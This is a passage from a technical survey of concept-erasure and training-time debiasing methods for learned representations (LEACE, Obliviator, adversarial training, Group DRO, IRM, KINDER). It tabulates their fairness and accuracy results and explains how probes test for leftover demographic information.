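|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE, frozen head | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, retrained head | 78.1% | 0.158 |

With the frozen head, erasure removed more than half of the gender gap. Retraining the head recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but also brought back about two-thirds of the gap that erasure had removed. The edited vectors were the same in both cases, so LEACE can look very different depending on which result a paper reports.

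Testing with a frozen head shows how the existing classifier's predictions change when the eraser removes the linear trace of gender. Retraining the head produces a new classifier, which can learn to rely on whatever gender-related evidence the eraser left behind. Anyone who plans to retrain the head before deployment needs the results from a retrained head.

### Readers that are not linear

Suppose a feature is either 2 or −2 for women, with equal probability, and always 0 for men. Both groups average 0, so linear guardedness holds, but the square of the feature separates them perfectly. A head with one hidden layer can approximate this square, so the guarantee doesn't cover such a head.

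One response is to run a linear method on a much larger set of nonlinear features. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two vectors are by, in effect, comparing them on such a set of features. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies the R-LACE game in this space. At best, this stops classifiers that are linear in the chosen kernel's features from recovering the concept. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted with one kernel do not generalize well to others.

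Density matching tries to make the groups' entire distributions the same. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduces LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions and minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups:

MMD² = (average similarity between two women) + (average similarity between two men) − 2 × (average similarity between a woman and a man).

With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses r, and a smaller r removes more of the concept but also more of everything else. Training makes the discrepancy small but not zero, so the group averages may still differ slightly. One version of LEOPARD therefore applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first.

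### Obliviator

Obliviator minimises a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH),

where K holds the similarity between every pair of representations, L holds the similarity between every pair of concept labels, and H subtracts averages. The value is high when people with similar representations tend to share a gender. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

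*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* describes a method that repeats two steps. First, a small network transforms the vectors to lower their HSIC with the concept while maintaining a high HSIC with the original vectors and, if available, the task labels. Second, the method looks for functions of the new vectors that covary strongly with the information worth keeping and not at all with the concept. The values of those functions become the input for the next round.

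The loop matters because when the researchers trained a single network in one go, gender and profession accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off before gender reached chance. In one such run, neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine still predicted it correctly about 80% of the time. The researchers therefore test each representation with ten classifiers of two kinds and report the highest accuracy.

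Obliviator reduced accuracy in predicting the concept to chance on every dataset. On versions of BERT fine-tuned for the task, the best competing method left accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. The competitors included AdS and FaRM, which retrain the language model to hide the concept, so access to the encoder's weights did not guarantee lower leakage. But full erasure was slow. On biographies encoded by the fine-tuned model, with profession labels, it took 5,900 seconds, including 5,596 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 63% to chance.

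How much task accuracy drops depends heavily on the data. The next table gives sentiment accuracy on the tweets. The vectors come from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, and erasure used no sentiment labels. Each column is for a different share of happy tweets in African-American English, with the reverse split among the sad tweets.

| Accuracy of the dialect probe | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
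|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

When the data is balanced, near-complete erasure lowers a sentiment classifier's accuracy by less than one point, but at the 80% skew it lowers accuracy by 14.6 points, to not much better than chance.

The fairness results suggest stopping earlier. At the 80% skew, the gap in true positive rates had fallen from 0.38 to 0.09 by the time the dialect probe's accuracy had fallen to 65%. Reducing the probe's accuracy further, to 55%, lowered sentiment accuracy by another six points and did not change the gap.

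On the biographies, erasure reduced the gap from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 with DeepSeek, a larger language model. With profession labels, the Obliviator researchers saw only a mild loss of accuracy on DeepSeek. They infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. This can be only partly right, because full independence makes the predictions satisfy demographic parity, and Zhao and Gordon's bound then implies errors whenever men and women differ in how common each profession is.

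### Erasing without task labels

A method from October 2026 reports much better trade-offs, and it uses no task labels. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder that turns the representation x into a code z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z together with the concept label c. The loss is

average of ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c).

The first term rewards the encoder for keeping the information the decoder needs. The decoder receives the gender label separately, so z doesn't have to contain it, and the second term penalises z if it does. After training, z replaces x.

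The researchers compared profession accuracy on the biographies at roughly equal leakage. Always guessing "male" on this dataset is right 53.7% of the time. The figures for Obliviator run from its weaker to its stronger version.

| Language model | Gender probe | New method | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
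| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

These figures are favourable to both methods, because the researchers ran each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. The LLaMA result is also still well above chance. On DeepSeek, even 70% is a substantial drop from the 84.8% that a probe reaches on unedited vectors. This fits poorly with the mild loss in the Obliviator paper.

The method's theorem assumes that a representation x is built from the concept and a second ingredient, U, that contains everything else. It also assumes that U is independent of the concept, that the decoder rebuilds x perfectly, and that z is exactly independent of the concept. Under these assumptions, z keeps all the information in U, and even a nonlinear predictor cannot recover the concept from z.

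The biographies don't meet the first condition, because profession belongs in U and is related to gender. The researchers acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are then incompatible. They simulated the problem with a four-valued concept that they made increasingly dependent on one of three other features. The probe stayed near its chance level of 25% throughout. The feature tied to the concept gradually became harder to recover, while the other two were almost fully preserved.

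Training doesn't reach exact independence either. The researchers tested 20 separate samples of tweets for remaining dependence on dialect. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected any. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 10 of the 20 samples on the sentiment task and in 13 on a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. On unedited BERT vectors, it detected dependence every time, even with 1,000 tweets. The method removes most of the dependence, but an attacker with enough data could find some of what remains.

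Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

### How far the guarantees reach

| Method | Readers it provably stops | Conditions |
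|---|---|---|
| INLP, R-LACE | None beyond the classifiers tried | Training must succeed |
| Mean Projection | Linear predictors, under convex losses | Concept with two values; correct group averages |
| LEACE, SPLINCE | Linear predictors, under convex losses | Correct covariances |
| Kernel erasure | At best, readers linear in the kernel's features | Same kernel; training must succeed |
| LEOPARD, Obliviator | All readers, if the dependence is exactly zero | Not met exactly in practice |
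| Autoencoder of October 2026 | All readers, if the dependence is exactly zero | Keeping everything else also requires perfect reconstruction and an independent U |

"Correct" here means correct for the data the classifier will be used on. LEACE makes the covariance exactly zero on the sample used to fit it. If later biographies come from a different website and have different group averages, some covariance returns. The nonlinear methods have the same weakness, and they need more data because they estimate a whole distribution rather than an average.

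Linear methods can remove several concepts. LEACE can delete the directions for gender and race together or one after the other, since a later linear edit can't create covariance with a concept already removed. But removing gender and race as separate labels can leave information about their combination. Suppose a feature averages +1 for Black women and white men, and −1 for white women and Black men, in groups of equal size. It averages zero for women, for men, for Black people and for white people, so LEACE doesn't change it. To remove it, the user has to treat the four combinations as four values of one concept, which deletes up to three dimensions.

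The guarantees also cover only the edited layer. Any later layers are nonlinear and may reconstruct the concept from the edited vectors. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, fitting each edit on vectors already changed by the earlier edits. They tested this by removing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. Spectral attribute removal, which deletes the same covariance but doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. The layers after each edit are frozen, so it matters where an eraser moves the vectors, as it does with a frozen head.

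## How does training-time debiasing work, and what does it guarantee?

Training-time debiasing adjusts the encoder and the head together, so the encoder can change to fit the training objective. Methods differ in what that objective constrains, which largely determines which tests the trained classifier passes.

| What the objective constrains | Methods | Labels needed besides task labels | Test it targets |
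|---|---|---|---|
| The representation | Adversarial training, contrastive losses, a projection inside the network | Concept | Probe |
| Gaps between groups' predictions | Penalties, adaptive reweighting | Concept | Error rates by group |
| The loss in each group | Balanced sampling, group distributionally robust optimization | Concept | Worst-group accuracy |
| The best head in each environment | Invariant risk minimization | Environment, such as the website a text came from | Accuracy in a new environment |
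| Pairs of edited inputs | Counterfactual augmentation | None, but the concept must be editable | Change the concept and compare |

All of these methods can train the whole network, but many experiments train only part of it. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen and colleagues froze the pretrained language models and trained only a smaller network on top of them, so their results don't show what retraining BERT itself would achieve.

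### A dataset with a misleading shortcut

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) contains an example small enough to solve exactly. Each image shows a red or green handwritten digit and has one of two equally common labels. The classifier should ignore colour. The digit's shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time. Its colour does so 90% of the time in half of the data and 80% in the other half, or 85% overall. Among images with the same label, shape and colour are unrelated.

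Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so when colour and shape indicate different labels, the classifier predicts the one indicated by colour. Its accuracy is 85%, but this would fall to 10% on new data where colour indicated the correct label only 10% of the time.

### Adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, wanted a model trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, to work on another, such as book reviews. They added an adversary, a second classifier that uses the representation to guess which kind of data an example came from. Fairness researchers have the adversary guess the concept instead. The joint loss is

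E = (average task loss) − λ · (average adversary loss).

Training moves the encoder and head towards a lower E and the adversary towards a higher E, which means a lower loss of its own. One update works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the representation. The head predicts the task label from it, and the adversary predicts the concept.
2. The head's weights move to lower the task loss, and the adversary's weights move to lower the adversary loss.
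3. Each encoder weight w moves to w − μ · (slope of the task loss − λ · slope of the adversary loss), where μ is the step size.

Suppose an encoder weight that picks up the pronoun equals 1, and raising the weight would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary loss at a rate of 0.5. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 · (−0.3 + 0.5) = 0.98, so the encoder picks up the pronoun slightly less. With λ = 0.5, the new weight is 1.005, so it picks up the pronoun slightly more.

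Ganin and colleagues implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, so standard training software can run the whole update. Examples without a task label can still be used to train the adversary.

If the adversary can learn any function and always reaches its lowest possible loss, then as λ grows the optimum approaches a representation that is independent of the concept. A more limited adversary still limits the gap in selection rates, but only if it could learn every rule that the head could learn, a condition that Ganin and colleagues also attach to their own guarantee. The gap is limited because the head's decision can serve as a guess about the concept. If the head selects 60% of men and 50% of women, guessing "man" for everyone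 selected and "woman" for everyone else is right 55% of the time in a balanced sample. So if the best adversary is right at most 55% of the time, the selection rates can't differ by more than 10 points.

In practice, though, an adversary's failure to predict a concept is weak evidence that the concept has been removed. Suppose the adversary has learned that a positive number means "woman". If the encoder reverses the sign of that number, the adversary misclassifies everyone, but the representation contains as much information about gender as before. A high adversary loss at the end of training may therefore mean only that the adversary hasn't yet adjusted to changes in the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg could still recover concepts with a new classifier after adversarial training. Kumar and colleagues also showed that keeping some of the concept can widen the task classifier's margin, which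 is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training points.

Later versions use stronger adversaries. The *fairlib* library includes methods with several adversaries, and some of these methods add a penalty that makes each adversary use different aspects of the representation. Even so, the adversarial method in the Obliviator comparison did not hide the concept completely.

Full independence can also be undesirable. In the digit data, an adversary can predict colour from shape alone with 67.5% accuracy, because both are related to the label. Requiring full independence therefore rules out a classifier that uses only shape. One of the best remaining classifiers follows the shape but reverses a random 26% of its answers when shape and colour agree. It is only 59% accurate, and it must use colour to determine which answers may be reversed. Giving the adversary the task label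 as well, an option in *fairlib*, avoids this problem because shape reveals nothing about colour once the label is known.

### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss needs no adversary. It compares the representations in a batch of training examples. For example i, with representation hᵢ scaled to length 1, the loss is the average over all other examples p in the same class of

−log [ exp(hᵢ · hₚ / τ) / Σ exp(hᵢ · h_q / τ) ],

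where q runs over all the other examples and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss is low when members of a class are close together and far from everyone else. Shen and colleagues use it twice:

total loss = prediction loss + α · contrast(task label) − β · contrast(concept).

The term with the plus sign pulls the representations of surgeons together and away from those of nurses. The term with the minus sign discourages separate clusters of men and women, so the groups mix. One version mixes them across the whole batch to encourage demographic parity, and another mixes them only within each task label to encourage equal opportunity.

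On the tweets, mixing across the batch lowered leakage from 87.9% to 54.2%, while mixing within each label lowered it only to 80.1%. On the biographies, mixing across the batch lowered leakage from 98.0% to 76.3%, but the gap in true positive rates did not shrink. Shen and colleagues suspect that the loss works poorly with 28 professions, since it worked better with only two.

This loss has weaker theoretical support than an ideal adversary. A contrastive loss gives a lower bound on how much information the representation contains about the concept, and lowering that bound doesn't ensure that the information itself falls.

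### Penalties on group gaps

A training objective can also target the gaps between groups directly. Error rates change in jumps as the weights change, which makes them unsuitable for gradient training, so researchers usually penalise differences in loss instead:

average loss + λ · Σ |L(y, a) − L(y)|.

Here L(y, a) is the average loss for people with task label y and concept value a, and L(y) is the average for everyone with label y. If female surgeons have a higher loss than surgeons overall, the penalty gives them more weight in training and male surgeons less. FairBatch, another method in *fairlib*, has a similar effect by changing how often each group appears in the training batches.

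When the penalty reaches zero, the groups have equal average losses, but their error rates can still differ. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for 90% of the men and 0.1 for the rest. For the women, the probability is 0.84 for 80% of them and 0.4 for the rest. The average losses are almost identical, at 0.325 for men and 0.323 for women, but the classifier gets the correct answer for 90% of the men and 80% of the women.

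This objective does not train the model to hide the concept. In Shen and colleagues' tests on the tweets, FairBatch raised the fairness score from 61.2 to 90.6, but leakage stayed at about 88%. A model like this can pass an equal-opportunity test even though a probe can still detect the concept.

### Balancing groups and protecting the worst one

Balanced sampling drops or repeats training examples until every combination of task label and concept is equally common. In the digit data, colour then no longer predicts the label, so the best classifier uses only shape. The table compares balanced sampling with the other two solutions.

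| Training | What the classifier uses | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy if colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Colour | 85% | 10% |
| Full independence from colour | Shape, partly reversed according to colour | 59% | 79% |
| Balanced groups | Shape | 75% | 75% |

The classifier reaches 79% accuracy because it treats colour as evidence against the label it is associated with, so this score doesn't show robustness. Its accuracy would fall to 56% if colour always matched the correct label. Only the classifier trained on balanced groups is equally accurate in both cases.

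Balancing works perfectly here because shape and colour are unrelated within each label. If people wrote red digits differently from green ones, the best classifier on balanced data might still use colour to interpret the shape.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

min over f, max over g, of L_g(f),

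where L_g(f) is the average loss of classifier f in group g. In practice, training gradually shifts weight towards the groups with high losses. At the optimum, no other classifier of the same type has a lower worst-group loss. The average loss on any new mix of the same groups can't exceed that worst loss either, though the bound fails if the examples within a group change, as when the mix of bird species changed. Group DRO doesn't equalise the groups or forbid the classifier from using the concept.

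A large network can fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so Group DRO and penalties on loss gaps between groups have almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong regularization or early stopping.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the encoder needs special training. They trained a network normally, froze the encoder, discarded the head, and fitted a new one on a small, balanced set of held-out examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds and blond from other hair, judging how two sentences are related, and detecting toxic comments.

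| Method | Birds | Hair | Sentences | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Training on a balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New head on a frozen encoder | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The new head roughly matched Group DRO on three of the four tasks, and it needed group labels only for the held-out examples. A further experiment explains why. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on data in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on images with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The encoder had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but the original head had given too much weight to the background.

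According to Kirichenko and colleagues, a follow-up study found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from Group DRO. Another follow-up study, in 2023, removed the need for a balanced set. Training a new head does not lower leakage, because it leaves the representation unchanged.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. It needs no concept labels, but it does need data from several environments, such as different websites or years, in which the concept relates to the task label to different degrees. The objective is

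minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w, h), subject to w being the best possible head for h in every environment e,

where h is the encoder, w is the head, and Lₑ is their average loss in environment e.

In the digit data, the two halves are the environments. With labels coded as +1 and −1 and squared error as the loss, the best predictions from colour alone are ±0.8 in the half where colour is right 90% of the time and ±0.6 in the other half, so no single head is best in both. The best predictions from shape alone are ±0.5 in both halves. IRM therefore selects shape, as balanced sampling does, but doesn't require anyone to specify which feature is the concept. If colour had been equally reliable in both halves, IRM would not have penalised its use. Likewise, it doesn't penalise a classifier for using gender if gender predicts profession equally well on every website.

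The constraint is hard to enforce, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Lₑ when all of f's outputs are scaled up)² ].

A slope of zero means that scaling the outputs up or down slightly wouldn't reduce the loss in that environment. This is a much weaker condition than having the best possible head. Kamath and colleagues changed the digit data so that shape is right 90% of the time and colour 80% and 75%. They then calculated the loss in a new environment where colour is right only 10% of the time:

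| Training | Loss in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.18 |
| Ordinary | 0.28 |
| IRM with the slope condition | 0.38 |

All three classifiers answer yes or no according to shape, but colour affects confidence most in the one with the slope condition. Adding more environments of this kind wouldn't help, because the slope changes linearly with colour's reliability, so a classifier with zero slope in two environments has zero slope in all of them.

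Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM can also fail when there are too few training environments. They modelled data with some features whose relation to the label is stable and others whose relation varies between environments. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM with a linear encoder recovers the right classifier only if there are more environments than varying feature dimensions. Otherwise, a classifier that uses only the varying features can have a lower training loss than the right one.

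For nonlinear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that almost minimises the penalised objective and behaves correctly on the training environments. In sufficiently different environments, it behaves like a classifier trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy falls almost to zero if the correlations that vary between environments reverse. They extended these results to several proposed replacements for IRM. The failures both teams found occur even with unlimited data, so larger samples from the same environments wouldn't fix them.

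### Counterfactual augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation changes the training data instead of the loss. It adds a copy of each biography with the concept changed, for example by replacing "she" with "he", and keeps the same profession label. Every text then appears equally often with each pronoun, so the pronoun carries no information about the profession. A classifier that minimises the loss on this data ignores the pronoun. Training can also penalise differences between the predictions for the two versions, which enforces this more directly.

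The method needs task labels and a way to edit the concept. It usually trains the encoder and head together, but it can also fit a new head on a frozen encoder.

The guarantee covers only what the edit changes. If the edit swaps pronouns but leaves "husband" in place, the classifier can still use "husband" as evidence of gender. The edit must also leave the correct label unchanged, which is hard to ensure in cases like the women's college and the chest X-ray. In practice, a trained classifier may also respond differently to texts unlike its training examples, so it still has to pass the edit test on new ones.

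### KINDER, an eraser inside the network

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, combined concept erasure with training. KINDER is a layer between the encoder and the head. It works in three steps:

1. It computes between 128 and 1,024 random cosine functions of the representation, which approximate a kernel.
2. It keeps a running average of these values for each group and finds the directions in which the averages differ.
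3. It removes those directions and passes the rest to the head.

KINDER trains the encoder and head on the ordinary task loss, with no added fairness term. Gradients pass through the projection layer, but training periodically recalculates the projection from the group averages instead of updating it by gradient. This requires concept labels during training, but not when the finished classifier makes predictions. The tests on biographies and tweets applied KINDER after training, so they don't measure its performance as a training-time method.

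Although the name refers to independence, the basic version guarantees only that the groups have equal averages on the cosine features. By the equal-means theorem behind LEACE, linear predictors using those features then can't predict the concept better than a constant guess, under convex losses. Other versions also match covariances and higher-order statistics, but they guarantee full independence only if the matched statistics determine each group's entire distribution. On the tweets, the basic version lowered a kernel measure of dependence by 2.5%, while a version that also matched second- and third-order statistics lowered it by 57%. During joint training, the task loss can reward the encoder for storing the concept in a form that the projection doesn't remove.

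Mogharabin and colleagues compared KINDER with other training-time methods on the task of predicting from hospital records whether a patient would die in hospital. The F1 score combines the share of deaths that the model predicts with the share of its predicted deaths that are correct. Each gap is the average of four differences between groups: in selection rate, true positive rate, equalized odds and accuracy.

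| Method | F1 | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7 | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| FairBatch | 39.7 | 0.5 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | 40.6 | 1.1 | 26.4 |
| KINDER | 46.2 | 0.9 | 22.1 |

Averaged over three runs, KINDER had the best F1 score, but none of the three debiasing methods reduced the race gap. Their race gaps varied too much between runs to rank the methods reliably, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points. In a separate single-run comparison, KINDER appeared to reduce the race gap from 23.2 to 15.4.

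## What does a probe's accuracy show after debiasing?

Researchers usually check a debiased model by training a new probe on its representations, whether the debiasing happened during or after training. A score near chance may mean that the concept is gone, but it may also mean that the probe is too simple, that it was tested on the same data the eraser was fitted to, or that it missed information that appears only among people with the same task label. A score above chance may reflect only the task label, if the label is correlated with the concept.

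### New probes after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg trained a sentiment classifier on balanced tweets together with an adversary trained to predict dialect. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy on separate development tweets was 49.0%, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the adversary's architecture on the same training tweets. The new probe's accuracy was 56.0% on the same development tweets and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

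The same thing happened with a second task (predicting whether a tweet mentions another user) and two more concepts (gender and age). The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in every case.

| Task | Concept | New probe, ordinary training | New probe, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
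| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once lowered the dialect probe's accuracy on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but the classifier could no longer learn sentiment with ten. Rare words may cause part of the remaining leakage. The tweets whose dialect the probes consistently identified correctly contained rarer words than the others, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training had updated the vectors for those words too few times to remove the dialect information.

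When most happy tweets are in one dialect, a probe can predict dialect fairly well from sentiment alone. To avoid the opposite mistake of overestimating how much dialect information remained, they trained and tested their probes on tweets in which sentiment and dialect were unrelated, even when the classifier had learned from skewed data.

A year later, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett et al., 2019), which Elazar co-authored, questioned the gender and age results. Barrett and colleagues trained probes on the original Twitter data, which came from only 436 people. When they applied the probes to other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, most of the leakage disappeared. For the classifier trained without an adversary, the age probe's accuracy fell from 67.9% on the original corpus to between 50% and 51% on the three new types of text. They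 concluded that the probes had learned quirks of one sample, which would not bias the classifier's decisions on other data.

This reply doesn't cover dialect, where the leakage was largest. It also applied old probes to new text instead of training new ones on it, so the representations may still reveal age in blogs through different cues. But it is right that a probe needs test data from new people, drawn from the population on which the classifier will be used.

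### Word vectors that only look neutral

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested one method from each family on word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. Hard-Debiased edits finished vectors by deleting a "gender direction", computed from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she". GN-GloVe trains new vectors with a loss that pushes gender into a single number in each vector, which the user then discards. Both methods had done well on the measure they were designed for, the difference between a word's similarity to "he" and its similarity to "she".

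For the first test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then clustered the debiased vectors for these words into two groups without using gender labels. For the second, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000.

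| Test | Hard-Debiased: before | Hard-Debiased: after | GN-GloVe: before | GN-GloVe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. Neither method moved the stereotyped words far from one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

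Some of that closeness reflects meaning, since nurses and caregivers do similar work, and vectors that lost it would be less useful. Gonen and Goldberg still count it as bias because a résumé classifier could learn from such words to favour men. Word vectors are used for many tasks, so there is no task label to separate the similarities a classifier needs from those it should ignore. Researchers can make that separation when the task is fixed, as in the work on conditional leakage below.

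### Fitting the probe on the right data

An auditor learns nothing from testing a linear probe on the data used to fit a linear eraser. After LEACE, the best linear probe on that data is always a constant guess. He et al. show how much this test can miss. They applied LEACE to celebrity photographs encoded by four vision models, then tried to recover attributes such as blond hair or high cheekbones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random photograph with the attribute gets a higher score than a random one without it, where chance is 0.5.

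| Probe after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the eraser's own data | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The ranges cover the four encoders, each averaged over 85 pairs of attributes. The neural network succeeds because LEACE constrains only averages. The linear probe scores slightly above chance because LEACE estimated those averages from a finite sample and so deleted a slightly wrong direction.

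He and colleagues estimate how large the second effect can be. If the representation has d dimensions and the eraser saw n examples, a share p of them with the concept, a linear probe could reach an AUROC of roughly

Φ(√[(d − 1) / (2n·p(1 − p))]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples, half of them women, this comes to about 0.65. With 100,000 examples it is about 0.55. A real attacker would do worse, because it has to estimate the leftover direction from data of its own.

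### Control tasks

A powerful probe, by contrast, may learn the concept from its own training labels by memorising particular inputs, even if the representation isn't organised around the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the word representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that all occurrences of "dog" might count as adverbs. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

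| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. Selectivity can also change how representations compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

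Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends them. Their use assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. Its probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

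Random labels can reveal memorisation only when inputs repeat, as words do. Each biography describes a different person, so a probe can't use a random gender label on one biography to predict the label on another, and testing on new people already checks for memorisation. A more useful control for debiasing is to shuffle the concept labels among people with the same task label, such as gender labels among people in the same profession. This keeps the link between gender and profession but removes any other link between gender and the text. If a probe does better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, it has found information about gender beyond what profession provides.

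*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for a different purpose. Its probes predict whether copying one of a language model's internal states into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. When the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, all 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

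### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort in bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the concept labels. The sender transmits them as follows:

1. The first block of labels goes without any help from a model, at a cost of one bit per label if the concept has two values.
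2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on the larger set, and the process repeats until no labels are left.

Suppose a probe sees 10,000 biographies and eventually gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9. If it reaches that probability after 100 examples, the message takes about 1,600 bits. If it can only guess until it has seen 5,000, the message takes about 5,760 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

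Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a neural network probe. The first number in each cell is for the real tags and the second for the random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags still took far more bits. Description length also stayed stable across ten probe designs, while accuracy did not.

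*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) used description length to measure the demographic information left after adversarial debiasing. A longer description length after debiasing means that an attacker needs more labelled examples or a more complicated probe to recover the information. All of the information may still be there, so making it harder to find gives little protection against a well-resourced attacker.

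### Separating the concept from the task label

None of these refinements tells an auditor whether a probe has found the concept itself or only the task label. He and colleagues address this by calculating the highest score that imputation, or guessing the concept from the label alone, could reach. Let β be the difference between two groups in the share of people with the positive label. The best possible AUROC from the label alone is

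0.5 + |β| / 2.

In the dataset in which 60% of men and 30% of women have the positive label, the chance that a randomly chosen man is positive and a randomly chosen woman is negative is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The chance that they have the same label is 46%, and a tie counts as half. Ranking people by their label therefore gives 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65, which matches the formula, since β is 0.3.

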